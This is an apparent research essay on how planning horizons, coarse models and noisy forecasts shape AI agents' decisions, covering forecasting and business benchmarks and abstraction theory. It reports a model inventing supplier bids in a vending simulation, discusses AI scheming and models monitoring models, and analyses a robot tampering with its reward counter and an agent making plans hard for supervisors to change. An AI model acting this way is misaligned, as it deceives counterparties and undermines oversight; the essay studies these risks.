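If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI forecaster's lead over human experts should shrink to nothing as forecasts look further ahead. The best public data mainly cover short-range forecasts. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

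The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate, and it plans a new round. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' score gives equal total weight to their 57 resolved questions from prediction platforms and to 521 questions generated from datasets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, also from July, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that some AI systems may simply be copying market prices. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but it also cites Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose professionals have beaten AI systems by a large margin in every quarterly contest. The questions in those contests are also all short-term.

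None of this shows how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out in 2026 that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons. Researchers mostly have to wait to score longer forecasts. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July of that year, describes an AI forecast of whether colds will become half as common by 2040, which nobody can score for 14 years. The current results are equally consistent with Barak and Edelman's view and with AI soon outpredicting people at every horizon.

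### Running a simulated business

Business simulations test decisions over longer periods. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a language-model agent runs a fictional start-up for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. It sets prices, buys advertising and funds research whose benefits arrive weeks later. Each model had three attempts.

| Player | Final cash, best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
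| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

The other 13 models all finished below $1 million. The rules that beat every model keep prices fixed, concentrate on a few groups of customers and adjust capacity to recent use. The success of these rules of thumb seems to fit Barak and Edelman's argument, although the researchers found the rules by trying many settings in the simulator. They also roughly estimate that a company could make up to $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the rules earned. Even if unpredictability puts much of that out of reach, better decisions could probably earn far more than the rules did.

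The length of the simulation does not explain the models' failures either. When the researchers shortened it to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money. Stronger models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than weaker ones, so skill still made a difference that far ahead.

*MerchantBench* (2026) tested eight models at running an online shop for a simulated year. The best set-up ended with 27.3% of the average final assets of human participants. If a year were too long for skill to matter, the gap should have been much smaller. However, some agents gradually stopped acting or failed to respond to delayed feedback, so part of the gap reflects poor persistence rather than poor foresight.

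Results from a simulated vending-machine business are similar. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had made $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that by August, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in a competitive run, partly by inventing bids from suppliers. That kind of deception increases profit within a single negotiation and needs no long-range plan.

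The simulations are evidence against a strong version of the unpredictability argument, in which skill stops mattering within a year. They provide little evidence about what happens over a decade, or about the real economy, where far more people react to one another. They also show that the AI systems of mid-2026 were poor at running a business, although the vending-machine scores were rising quickly.

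### What Barak has said since

The 2022 essay came with a note that it fitted Barak's views better than Edelman's, and Barak has kept writing about the subject. Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) described exponential gains in capability but no very significant scheming or collusion among models so far. Developers can therefore use models to monitor other models, which supports the essay's assumption that people will have AI on their side. Barak added that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

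In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Barak expected AI to become far more intelligent than people and worried that people might find it hard to resist giving it more control for economic or military advantage. Barak thinks they can still choose not to. This worry partly conflicts with the 2022 essay, in which a board had little to gain from an AI chief executive. But speed and short-range skill could be enough to make handing over control attractive, and an AI that gained power this way would not have needed to foresee the distant future.

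## When distant detail can be dropped without changing the decision

An agent has to describe distant events roughly when it can't predict them in detail. It can also leave out detail it could predict, as long as that detail wouldn't change what it does now. Researchers can state exactly when this condition holds. When it holds only approximately, they can calculate an upper limit on how much the agent might lose by leaving the detail out.

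### Merging states exactly

Suppose two states of the coffee robot's office differ only in the colour of a poster. No reward depends on the poster, and it has no influence on where the robot ends up, so the robot can treat the two states as one without any loss. Researchers call such states *bisimilar*. A planner can put states s and t in the same group if two conditions hold for every action a:

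- the immediate rewards are equal, so R(s, a) = R(t, a);
- for every group C, the chance of moving from s into C equals the chance of moving from t into C.

The definition refers to the groups it defines, so a planner has to apply it in stages. The planner first groups all states that offer the same rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of leading to other groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

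This procedure preserves delayed consequences. In the server-room example, the failure that the dripping water causes at step 40 has its own reward, so it starts in a separate group. On the next pass, the state just before the failure splits off from similar states that don't lead to one. The distinction moves back one step with each pass, and after about 30 passes it separates a wet floor at step 10 from a dry one. A planner that merges only bisimilar states therefore makes the same decision about the shortcut as one with full detail.

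However, bisimulation preserves only what affects the reward. If the designers forgot to penalize the server's failure, and the failure didn't affect the reward in any other way, the wet and dry floors would be bisimilar. The planner could merge them and still have the best plan according to its reward function.

Exact merging also tends to save very little. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) points out that the states must match under every action, including actions that no sensible agent would take. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) notes that tiny numerical differences are enough to prevent a match. If the robot's wheels slip 10% of the time in one corridor and 10.1% in another, the planner has to keep the corridors separate. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) applied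 exact bisimulation to three standard test problems and got no compression in any of them.

### How small errors grow with the horizon

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, studied planners that merge states which are merely similar. Let Q*(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. One of their methods merges two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

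V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

The loss from merging states is V*(s) − V(s), where V*(s) is the best value the agent could achieve from s with full detail and V(s) is the value it achieves by following the plan it made with merged states.

The planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice in this formula. Each step that the agent predicts with merged states can add an error of up to ε, so its estimate of an action's value can be wrong by up to ε/(1−γ). If it overrates a poor action and underrates a good one by that much, it can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) on a single choice. It can make the same mistake at every later step, which multiplies the possible loss by another factor of 1/(1−γ).

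The table shows the result for ε = 0.001.

| γ | Horizon in steps | Highest possible value | Limit on the loss | Limit as a share of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | No guarantee |

The limit in the last row is higher than the most an agent could ever earn, so it rules nothing out. To restore a 2% guarantee at γ = 0.99, the planner would have to cut ε to 0.0001, even though the values it compares are up to ten times larger.

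These are worst cases, and real losses can be far smaller. Abel and colleagues tested the method on Taxi, a small simulated task of picking up passengers and delivering them, with γ = 0.95. Merging with ε up to about 0.02 didn't reduce the reward, although the formula allowed a loss of up to 16 out of a possible 20. With slightly more merging, the taxi earned no reward, because the merged states left out information needed to complete the task. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly equal plans, performance declined gradually instead. Good results with a coarse model are therefore weak evidence that a slightly coarser one would also work.

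This method is also hard to use in practice, because a planner can find the exact Q* values only by solving the full problem, which is the work that merging states is meant to avoid. Abel and colleagues offer an alternative that merges states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. A planner can check this similarity before solving the problem, but the guarantee is much weaker. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it allows any possible loss of value once ε exceeds about 0.000055.

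Later research has tightened the limits, but they still depend on the horizon. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) gives a limit of 2ε/(1−γ), but its condition is stricter, because ε caps a distance between states that already includes differences in their futures. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an earlier limit of this form as loose when γ is large, and derives tighter ones. For coarse plans that an agent carries out through options, *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves a limit that again has (1−γ)² in the denominator.

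Without discounting, the distance between two states can be infinite. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, explain why by treating the distance as the result of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, and a matcher picks the most similar action in the other state. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and the game continues from the two states that follow. The distance is the highest total score the challenger can force.

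That total stays finite if the matcher can bring the two copies of the world into the same state, because they no longer differ after that. Suppose that taking the same action from any two states gives probability distributions over next states that overlap by at least a share α. The distance is then at most Δ/α, where Δ is the largest possible difference in reward for one step. If Δ is 1 and α is 0.1, the distance can't exceed 10, no matter how patient the agent is.

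Distant detail can become unimportant even to an agent that doesn't discount, if differences die out over time. Which side of the corridor the robot used on Monday probably won't matter by Friday. But a broken server that nobody can repair stays broken, and if that lowers the robot's reward at every step, the distance between the situations with the server broken and working is infinite.

### Why most distant detail might not matter

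All these theorems compare a coarse model with a complete one, but nobody has a complete model of the real future. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out much of modern decision theory. Savage's ideal decision-maker considers everything that might happen and chooses a single plan for a whole lifetime. He thought this absurd as practical advice because nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

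People instead reason about what Savage called a *small world*, in which each state stands for many states of the full *grand world*. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, may treat owning each one as a fixed outcome, although the value of owning it depends on later illnesses, holidays and repair bills. Reasoning this way leads to the right choice if the value assigned to each outcome is the correct average over everything that might follow, just as a planner with a cut-off chooses correctly if its summary values are accurate. Savage knew of no practical test for whether a small world meets this condition, and saw that as a reason for caution.

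The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect that small worlds often work. He starts with the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player has a 1% chance of reversing it. After 100 players the message is right only 57% of the time, and after 500 it is practically a coin toss. Information survives a long enough chain only if almost every link passes it on almost perfectly.

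The same applies to chains of physical events. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of the molecules, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. A long-range forecast of the gas needs only those three quantities. Information can also survive in many noisy copies, because averaging them removes much of the noise.

If most of the world works like this, the robot's model of Friday needs to include the battery, the stock of coffee and anything broken, but not Monday's route. H-JEPA's higher levels similarly kept a walking robot's location and lost the pose of its legs. But the mathematical result concerns the limit of an endless chain, so it doesn't establish whether Friday is far enough away. The result also gives planners a reason to track permanent changes, since only these persist.

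Wentworth's argument concerns what an agent can infer, not what it causes. The robot's movements may still affect next month's weather, even though nobody could trace the effect. Whether the robot may ignore such effects depends on how they add up.

### Remote effects that may not cancel

Moral philosophers have long debated whether people can ignore distant effects, because consequentialism, the view that the best act is the one with the best consequences, seems to require considering all of them. J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), compared remote effects to ripples on a pond, which soon fade to nothing. A related argument is that even though the effects may stay large, the good and bad possibilities cancel out because people have no idea which will occur.

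James Lenman attacked both ideas in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. The effects of that act grew instead of fading. Ordinary acts can have similar effects if they change who meets whom and therefore who is born. Lenman concluded that people know almost nothing about the overall consequences of what they do.

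In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defends cancellation for some cases and rejects it for others. If the robot passes a desk on the left instead of the right, it may delay someone by a second and, through a long chain of accidents, change the course of history. But for every way going left could turn out badly, there is an equally likely way going right could. The expected effects are equal, so a planner can leave them out. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

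*Complex cluelessness* arises when someone has particular reasons to expect large remote effects, but these reasons conflict and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves discusses charities that prevent malaria deaths. Saving lives may change population size and economic growth for generations, and there are serious arguments both that these changes would be good and that they would be bad. Leaving them out means assuming they add up to zero, which is as much of a guess as any other figure. Two planners with equally sensible coarse models could then reach opposite decisions.

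Cancellation is therefore a good reason to drop an effect only when the agent knows nothing about it. It also works only for an agent that compares expected values. Changes don't cancel under an impact penalty that adds up the size of every change, good or bad.

### A door that looks half open

Whether a plan works can depend on the difference between what an agent doesn't know and what its model ignores. In *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning*, Baum, Nicholson and Dix (2014) tested planners that describe some parts of a simulated world in detail and ignore features elsewhere. The planners had all the rules and probabilities of that world, so missing rules can't explain their failures.

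In the 3Doors problem, an agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid with three closed doors. Each move succeeds 80% of the time, and each attempt to open a door succeeds 10% of the time. The agent loses 1 unit for every step it spends away from the goal. With γ = 0.99999, an agent that never arrives loses 100,000, while the best plan loses 27.5. A full description has 1,600 states, but the coarse model begins with 212 because it records whether a door is open only in the squares next to that door.

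In squares where it ignores the door's state, the simplest version of the planner treats the door as equally likely to be open or closed. An agent standing beside a closed door can keep trying to open it, which takes ten steps on average, or step away to one of these squares and come back. According to the model, the door has a 50% chance of being open each time the agent returns, so the agent should need two round trips on average. Each takes an average of 2.5 steps, so this option appears to take only five. The door actually stays closed, and the agent walks back and forth forever.

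The planner estimated the value of this plan at −19.0, better than the best possible value of −27.5, but the true value was −100,000. Nothing in the estimate indicated the error. Merging states allows this kind of overestimate, which accurate models of options rule out.

Baum and colleagues call this the *ostrich effect*, because the plan favours places where the model omits unfavourable details. The underlying mistake is to treat a fixed fact as a random event. Retrying makes sense when each attempt has a new random outcome, as when the agent pushes at the door, but looking again at the same closed door doesn't change whether it is closed.

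Their repair, *locally uniform abstraction*, makes the planner compare states at the same level of detail. Before choosing an action, the planner finds the facts that the model omits from at least one of the states the agent could reach next. It then ignores those facts in all of those states by averaging the values of versions that differ only in those facts. The planner no longer compares a square with a closed door to one where the door's position is unrecorded, so stepping away and back offers no advantage.

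After the repair, a door can fully affect a choice only where the model records it in every possible next state, so the detailed area has to extend a little further. If the area is too small, the planner may also switch endlessly between two plans. Baum and colleagues addressed this with *policy-based refinement*. Wherever the planned action depends on whether a door is open, the planner adds the door to the neighbouring squares, until the door no longer makes a difference. With both changes, the planner found the best route from the start in all ten runs, using 226 states on average. It still overestimated the plan's value, at −22.5.

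### Keys far from their doors

In two harder problems, the doors are locked and each key is far from the door it opens. The agent can carry only one of the three keys at a time in one problem, and all three in the other. Baum and colleagues also tried *proximity-based refinement*, which estimates how likely the agent is to visit each state soon, allowing for changes of plan, and adds detail to the most likely ones. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs at γ = 0.99999, followed by the average size of the final model as a share of the full set of states.

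| Refinement method | 3Doors, no keys | One key at a time | Up to three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | 10 (14%) | 0 (5%) | 0 (2%) |
| Proximity-based | 10 (86%) | 4 (65%) | 3 (33%) |
| Both | 10 (85%) | 8 (72%) | 7 (46%) |

Policy-based refinement alone failed every time because it considers one feature at a time. Near the key, the model leaves out the door, so picking up the key seems pointless. Near the door, the model leaves out how the agent could have obtained the key, so the door seems impossible to open. Adding either detail without the other brings no apparent benefit.

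Proximity-based refinement doesn't identify the connection between the key and the door either. It adds detail along the routes the agent might take, and in some runs this happens to cover both. The planner usually succeeded with both methods, but the final models contained 72% and 46% of all states, so much of the saving from using a coarse model was lost.

The planning horizon mattered too. At γ = 0.95, a horizon of 20 steps, the planner with both methods failed all ten runs of the three-key problem. Success was then worth −18.99 and failure −20, so even perfect planning would have gained the agent only about one unit.

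The agent did better when it could replan as it moved, reaching the goal in more than 90% of runs of the three-key problem. Baum and colleagues also tested a robot that passes through 25 rooms and has to deal with a light in each, a problem with about 839 million states. The robot reached the last room in almost half the runs, in one case with a model of only about 2,000 states. Runs failed when the model grew much larger, because planning became too slow. Performance therefore depended much more on which details the model included than on how many.

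Replanning doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, though, and Baum and colleagues assume that failures are generally not fatal. Their proximity measure does give extra weight to states the agent can't leave. An earlier method tended to drop such states as unlikely, so its designers had to add a special rule to keep them.

A planner can use a much coarser model for tasks that require a key if it measures the similarity of situations by their consequences. Rosas tested such a planner on DoorKey, in which an agent must fetch a key to open a door and reach its goal. The planner found an optimal policy while keeping the equivalent of only 13% of the original state-action pairs. Having the key and lacking it lead to different futures, so a similarity measure that takes the future into account can distinguish the two situations even when the door is far away.

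Rosas also proposes a rule for when to add detail. The planner starts with a coarse model and refines it once the remaining error in solving that model is as small as the error caused by its coarseness, because more work on the coarse problem would then gain little. But the planner needs those distances before it can build the coarse model, and calculating them requires a good model of the full problem or an approximation to one. Rosas tested only problems small enough to write out in a table. For a new problem on the scale of next year's events, an agent would have to learn which details belong together from similar past situations, and it could easily miss a connection it had never encountered.

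### Planning towards impossible targets

The agent in 3Doors aimed for a real place by an impossible route, but an agent can also aim for a situation that can't exist. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) identifies this as a common failure and a safety risk in agents that use generative models to propose targets. These models produce new examples that resemble the ones they learned from, but a plausible example may not correspond to a state that the agent can reach.

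Suppose the coffee robot has often seen itself in the kitchen and often with a full battery. Its generator might combine the two and propose the target "in the kitchen, fully charged", although the trip from the charger always uses some power. If the robot adopts this target, it may travel back and forth between the charger and the kitchen without ever reaching it. Zhao finds that most agents of this kind trust the targets they generate, and calls the result *delusional planning*. Some targets are permanently impossible, while others are impossible only for now, such as being inside a laboratory that stays locked until morning.

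Comparing many targets makes the problem worse. If 5% of generated targets are impossible and the planner considers 50 of them, the list has a 92% chance of including at least one impossible target. Such a target can combine advantages that no real state has, so it may well look best. Coarse descriptions make impossible targets harder to detect because they may omit the fact that rules a target out, such as a lock on the room the agent plans to enter.

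Zhao's remedy is a *feasibility evaluator*, a separate learned component that estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed target, so that the agent can reject those it can't. To learn the difference, the evaluator needs examples of both reachable and unreachable targets. *Hindsight relabelling*, a common way to train agents that plan towards targets, provides only targets that are reachable from where the agent started, because it treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target.

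Zhao reports that adding the evaluator significantly improved performance in various kinds of planning agents. But the evaluator can make mistakes, most likely for distant targets, where the agent has the fewest completed attempts to learn from. It also checks only whether the agent can reach the target, so it would accept the shortcut through the server room.

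## Whether coarse forecasts amount to discounting

An agent that forecasts the distant future badly can make the same choices as one that cares little about it. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2022), the economists Gabaix and Laibson worked out when this happens. They were writing about people, but their mathematics applies to any agent that combines an uncertain forecast with what it already knows.

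### How noise turns into discounting

Suppose an agent is perfectly patient, so a unit of value counts the same whenever it arrives. The agent estimates the value u of a future event, starting with only the mean μ and variance σᵤ² of the values of such events. It then simulates the event and gets a signal s, which equals u plus random noise. If each step of delay adds an independent error with variance σₑ², the noise in a forecast t steps ahead has variance σₑ²t.

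The agent shouldn't take the signal at face value, because an extreme signal probably owes something to noise. Its best estimate lies between the usual value and the signal:

estimate = μ + D × (s − μ)

If D is too small, the agent ignores real differences between this event and a typical one, which adds (1 − D)²σᵤ² to its expected squared error. If D is too large, the agent lets in too much noise, which adds D²σₑ²t. The total is smallest when

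D(t) = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where α is σₑ²/σᵤ², the noise added per step relative to the natural variation between events. If the values and the noise both follow bell curves, no other way of combining them gives a smaller error.

The noise averages out over many forecasts, so the average estimate is μ + D(t)(u − μ). When μ is zero, this is D(t) × u, the true value multiplied by a number that shrinks with delay. This is as-if discounting, since the agent doesn't discount at all, but Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a standard model of impatience to its choices would recover D(t) as its discount function.

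The curve 1/(1 + αt) is *hyperbolic*, which means it falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With α = 0.1, an event 10 steps away gets half its true weight, one 30 steps away gets a quarter, and one 90 steps away gets a tenth. An agent with a constant discount factor that also halved values at 10 steps would give the event 90 steps away a weight of only 1/512.

A different pattern of noise gives a different discount curve. The discount factor is constant only if the noise variance grows exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption about people. It is more plausible for the chaotic systems that Barak and Edelman discuss. If forecast errors double at regular intervals, their variance quadruples each time, and once noise dominates the forecast, each doubling cuts D by about three quarters.

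### Estimates move towards the typical value

True discounting shrinks every distant value towards zero, whereas noisy forecasting shrinks it towards μ, the value the agent expected before making the forecast. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the difference with events that are worth 1 on average, using α = 0.1. The table applies their formula to three events at four distances.

| Steps until the event | Average estimate if true value is 3 | If true value is 0.5 | If true value is −1 |
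|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Only the event worth 3 behaves as ordinary discounting would predict. The event worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is. The harmful event looks neutral at 10 steps and beneficial beyond that, which no positive discount factor could produce.

Their pothole example shows how this can lead to harm. A driver sees a pothole in the distance and can swerve now at a loss of 2. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4, but most potholes are small, and the average loss from hitting one is 1. The driver's view is so poor that D is only 0.1, so the driver's estimate of the loss averages 1.3, and the driver doesn't swerve. The driver cares fully about the damage and makes the best use of the information available, but still hits the pothole.

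Gabaix and Laibson give several reasons why the prior mean, μ, is often close to zero, including that good and bad events are both common. But an AI system's prior expectations depend on its experience. An agent that rarely encountered serious delayed harm in training would expect little such harm, and would underestimate it most where its forecasts were least accurate.

### When the agent leaves features out

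Noise is one way for a forecast to be poor, but a coarse model omits things altogether. Gabaix and Laibson cover this case too. Suppose the value of a future event is the sum of N independent components of equal variance, and the agent simulates only n of them, using the average for the rest. Then

D = n/N

An agent that simulates 10 of 100 components responds, on average, to a tenth of any change in value. If simulating n components t steps ahead takes n × t units of work and the agent can do only C units, it can simulate C/t components. With N components in total, the average fraction of a change it responds to is D = C/(Nt). This is another hyperbola, and it holds until the event is close enough to simulate in full. An agent that keeps fewer features of more distant states can therefore look impatient because its computation is limited.

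Coarse representation is closest to discounting when its effect is averaged over many consequences. If a model keeps a tenth of the features, consequences get a tenth of their full weight on average, assuming that the features are equally important and that the agent has no special reason to keep some rather than others. But a discount factor gives every consequence at a particular delay the same weight, while the coarse model gives full weight to the consequences it records and none to the rest. For example, if the coffee robot's model leaves out the server, a server failure gets no weight.

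### The shortcut with a noisy forecast

In the server-room example, the robot weighs a series of small early gains against a large delayed loss. Suppose it is perfectly patient but has a noisy forecast, with μ = 0.

| α | Gain, as the robot estimates it | Loss, as the robot estimates it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.84 | 5.56 | Takes the shortcut |
| 0.1 | 7.19 | 10 | Refuses |

These estimates are averages, so noise could change the decision in either direction on a single occasion. The decision changes at an α of about 0.18, so a modest improvement in forecasting is enough to prevent the damage.

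A more pessimistic expectation would also make the robot refuse the shortcut. If it expected an average loss of 10 from a wet server room, it would estimate the loss at α = 0.2 to be about 14.4. But it would also estimate a loss of about 8.9 from a harmless wet floor, so it would turn down useful errands.

Better forecasting makes the robot safer in this example, but it can also make an agent more dangerous. Suppose the robot could spend ten steps tampering with its delivery counter, losing 1 unit per step, to collect 50 extra units at step 40. These are the same numbers as before with the signs reversed. At α = 0.2, the robot puts the loss at 5.84 and the gain at 5.56, so it leaves the counter alone. At α = 0.1, it forecasts better and tampering looks worthwhile, even though its goals and discount factor haven't changed.

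Gabaix and Laibson's model implies that short-sightedness caused by poor forecasts can vanish as an agent becomes more capable, though they don't discuss AI. Developers who see a weak agent ignore long-range schemes therefore can't assume that a stronger version will do the same. By contrast, with a true discount factor of 0.9, the robot would value the 50 units at only 0.74 even with a perfect forecast, and would still leave the counter alone.

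### Telling poor foresight from impatience

An agent that discounts the future and an agent that forecasts it badly can make identical choices. The most useful way to tell them apart is to improve their forecasts. Better forecasts will lead the poor forecaster to act more patiently but won't change the discounting agent's underlying preferences.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people's apparent impatience partly reflects poor foresight. People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to discount less, and people choose more patiently if they first have to spend time thinking about the decision. These results fit the theory but don't show how much of human impatience it explains.

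As-if discounting should also vary from one kind of task to another. In an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys choosing between rewards in an abstract computer task acted as though they discounted by 10% per second. The same monkeys showed very little discounting when similarly timed choices were presented as a search for food. An AI agent could likewise seem short-sighted about a company's finances but plan far ahead in a large software project, where it has had much more practice. A test in one field would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

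A third difference is in how an agent regards changing its mind. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that arrives ten steps later. The table shows what each reward is worth to an agent with a hyperbolic discount function and to one with a constant discount factor.

| Steps until the earlier reward | Hyperbolic, α = 0.1 | Constant, γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 for the earlier, 3.0 for the later | 4.0 for the earlier, 4.4 for the later |
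| 0 | 10 for the earlier, 7.5 for the later | 10 for the earlier, 11.1 for the later |

The agent with a constant discount factor prefers the later reward at both times. Waiting ten extra steps always multiplies value by γ¹⁰, whether those steps begin now or next year, so the passage of time alone never changes the agent's ranking. Researchers therefore call exponential discounting *time-consistent*.

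The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the larger reward but switches to the smaller one once that one is less than ten steps away. The ratio of the later reward's weight to the earlier one's is (1 + αt)/(1 + α(t + 10)), where t is the number of steps until the earlier reward. This ratio is close to 1 when both rewards are far off and falls as they approach, so the extra wait counts more against the later reward.

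If the agent truly discounts this way and can foresee the change, it has a reason to restrict its later choices. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a man who deletes a chess game from his tablet because he knows he will play it too much. A poor forecaster can also switch between the two rewards, but it has no reason to prevent the switch, because it expects its judgement to be better informed when the rewards are close.

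This difference could matter for safety, because an agent that wants to stop itself from abandoning a plan might make the plan hard for anyone to change, including the people supervising it. Neither poor foresight alone nor a constant discount factor gives an agent a reason to do this.

### Choosing how hard to look

So far the amount of noise has been fixed, but an agent can often make a better forecast by spending more effort on it. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, let the agent choose how precisely to simulate, weighing the cost of extra precision against the cost of mistakes. In their model, the best choice for a reward of size r gives

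α = 1 / (β|r|)

where β describes how strongly effort responds to the size of the reward. Doubling the reward halves α, so an agent looks more patient when more is at stake. People do tend to be more patient about larger sums, a pattern that psychologists call the *magnitude effect*.

Gershman and Bhui found support for the model in data from 1,382 people, some of whom had to justify their choices. Having to justify choices made people more patient and made their apparent discount rates vary less. Both effects were weaker for large rewards, perhaps because people were already thinking carefully about those. The model also explained the choices of another 1,284 people better than several standard alternatives. But in a new experiment with 221 people, a more flexible version of ordinary hyperbolic discounting fitted best, though the patterns the researchers had predicted still appeared.

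In the shortcut example, this kind of effort would help a lot. With β = 0.1, the loss of 50 gets an α of 0.2, as before, but each gain of 1 gets an α of 10 because such a small gain isn't worth much thought. The robot then estimates the total gain at 1.27 and the loss at 5.56, so it refuses the shortcut.

But the robot has to know that the stakes are high before it can decide to look carefully. In the experiments, people could read the size of each reward, but the size of a hidden harm isn't displayed. An agent that doesn't know a wet floor could damage a server will treat the wet floor as minor. Extra effort for large stakes helps only if a first look that takes little computation is good enough to detect them.

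### When a shorter horizon gives better plans

Poor forecasts can look like discounting, and they can also make real discounting useful. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that learn a world model from limited data and then plan as though it were exactly right. They explained why a smaller discount factor can help such an agent, and *POMRL* builds on this effect.

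A smaller discount factor γ can reduce *overfitting*, in which a system learns accidents of its data as if they were real patterns. An agent that compares many policies in a flawed model may pick one that looks good only because of the flaws. Lowering γ reduces the number of policies that could rank best. If γ is 0, the agent knows the rewards, and no two actions tie, only the policy of taking the largest immediate reward in every state can rank best, whatever the model predicts about later states. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can rank best when γ is large enough.

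Jiang and colleagues express the trade-off as a limit on how much value the agent can lose. Let H be the horizon that researchers use to judge the agent and h the shorter one it plans with. With 95% probability,

loss ≤ Rₘₐₓ × [ (H − h) + 2h² √( ln(40 × S × A × P) / 2n ) ]

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be optimal, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The term H − h is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when the agent plans with the full horizon. The other term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the agent gathers data. The best horizon is often between the shortest and the full horizon, and it lengthens as the agent gathers more data.

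The formula shows the shape of the trade-off better than it predicts actual losses. With 10 states, two actions and 10 trials of each action, its upper limit on losses is more than an agent could earn in total, at every planning horizon.

Experiments confirmed that the best planning horizon generally grows with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions each, and judged the agents with γ = 0.99. Agents that had learned from between 5 and 50 short runs did best, on average, when they planned with a γ below 0.65. The best γ increased with the amount of data in almost all the problems. In a larger test, the agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

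Later researchers have extended these results:

- *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the finding on random problems and found that the number of possible winning policies grows gradually with γ, which makes γ a useful control.
- *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave each state its own planning horizon, shorter where the model's errors accumulate faster, and agents learned more efficiently as a result.
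- *POMRL* found that accurate prior knowledge about how the world behaves lengthens the best horizon, much as extra data does.
- *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) suggests that short horizons may help most when an agent can see only part of its situation.

Tests on random problems probably overstate how well short horizons work, because states in these problems mix quickly and few actions have lasting effects. An agent that plans with γ = 0.65 will give almost no weight to a server failure 40 steps away, however good its model is. A smaller discount factor can therefore improve average results while making the agent ignore the delayed harm from rare actions.

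A more accurate model doesn't always support longer plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better over short distances, but over the longer distance the two most accurate did worse than random actions and tended to overshoot the goal. The versions also differed in how much recent history they used, and with only three versions tested on one task, it's unclear which difference was responsible.

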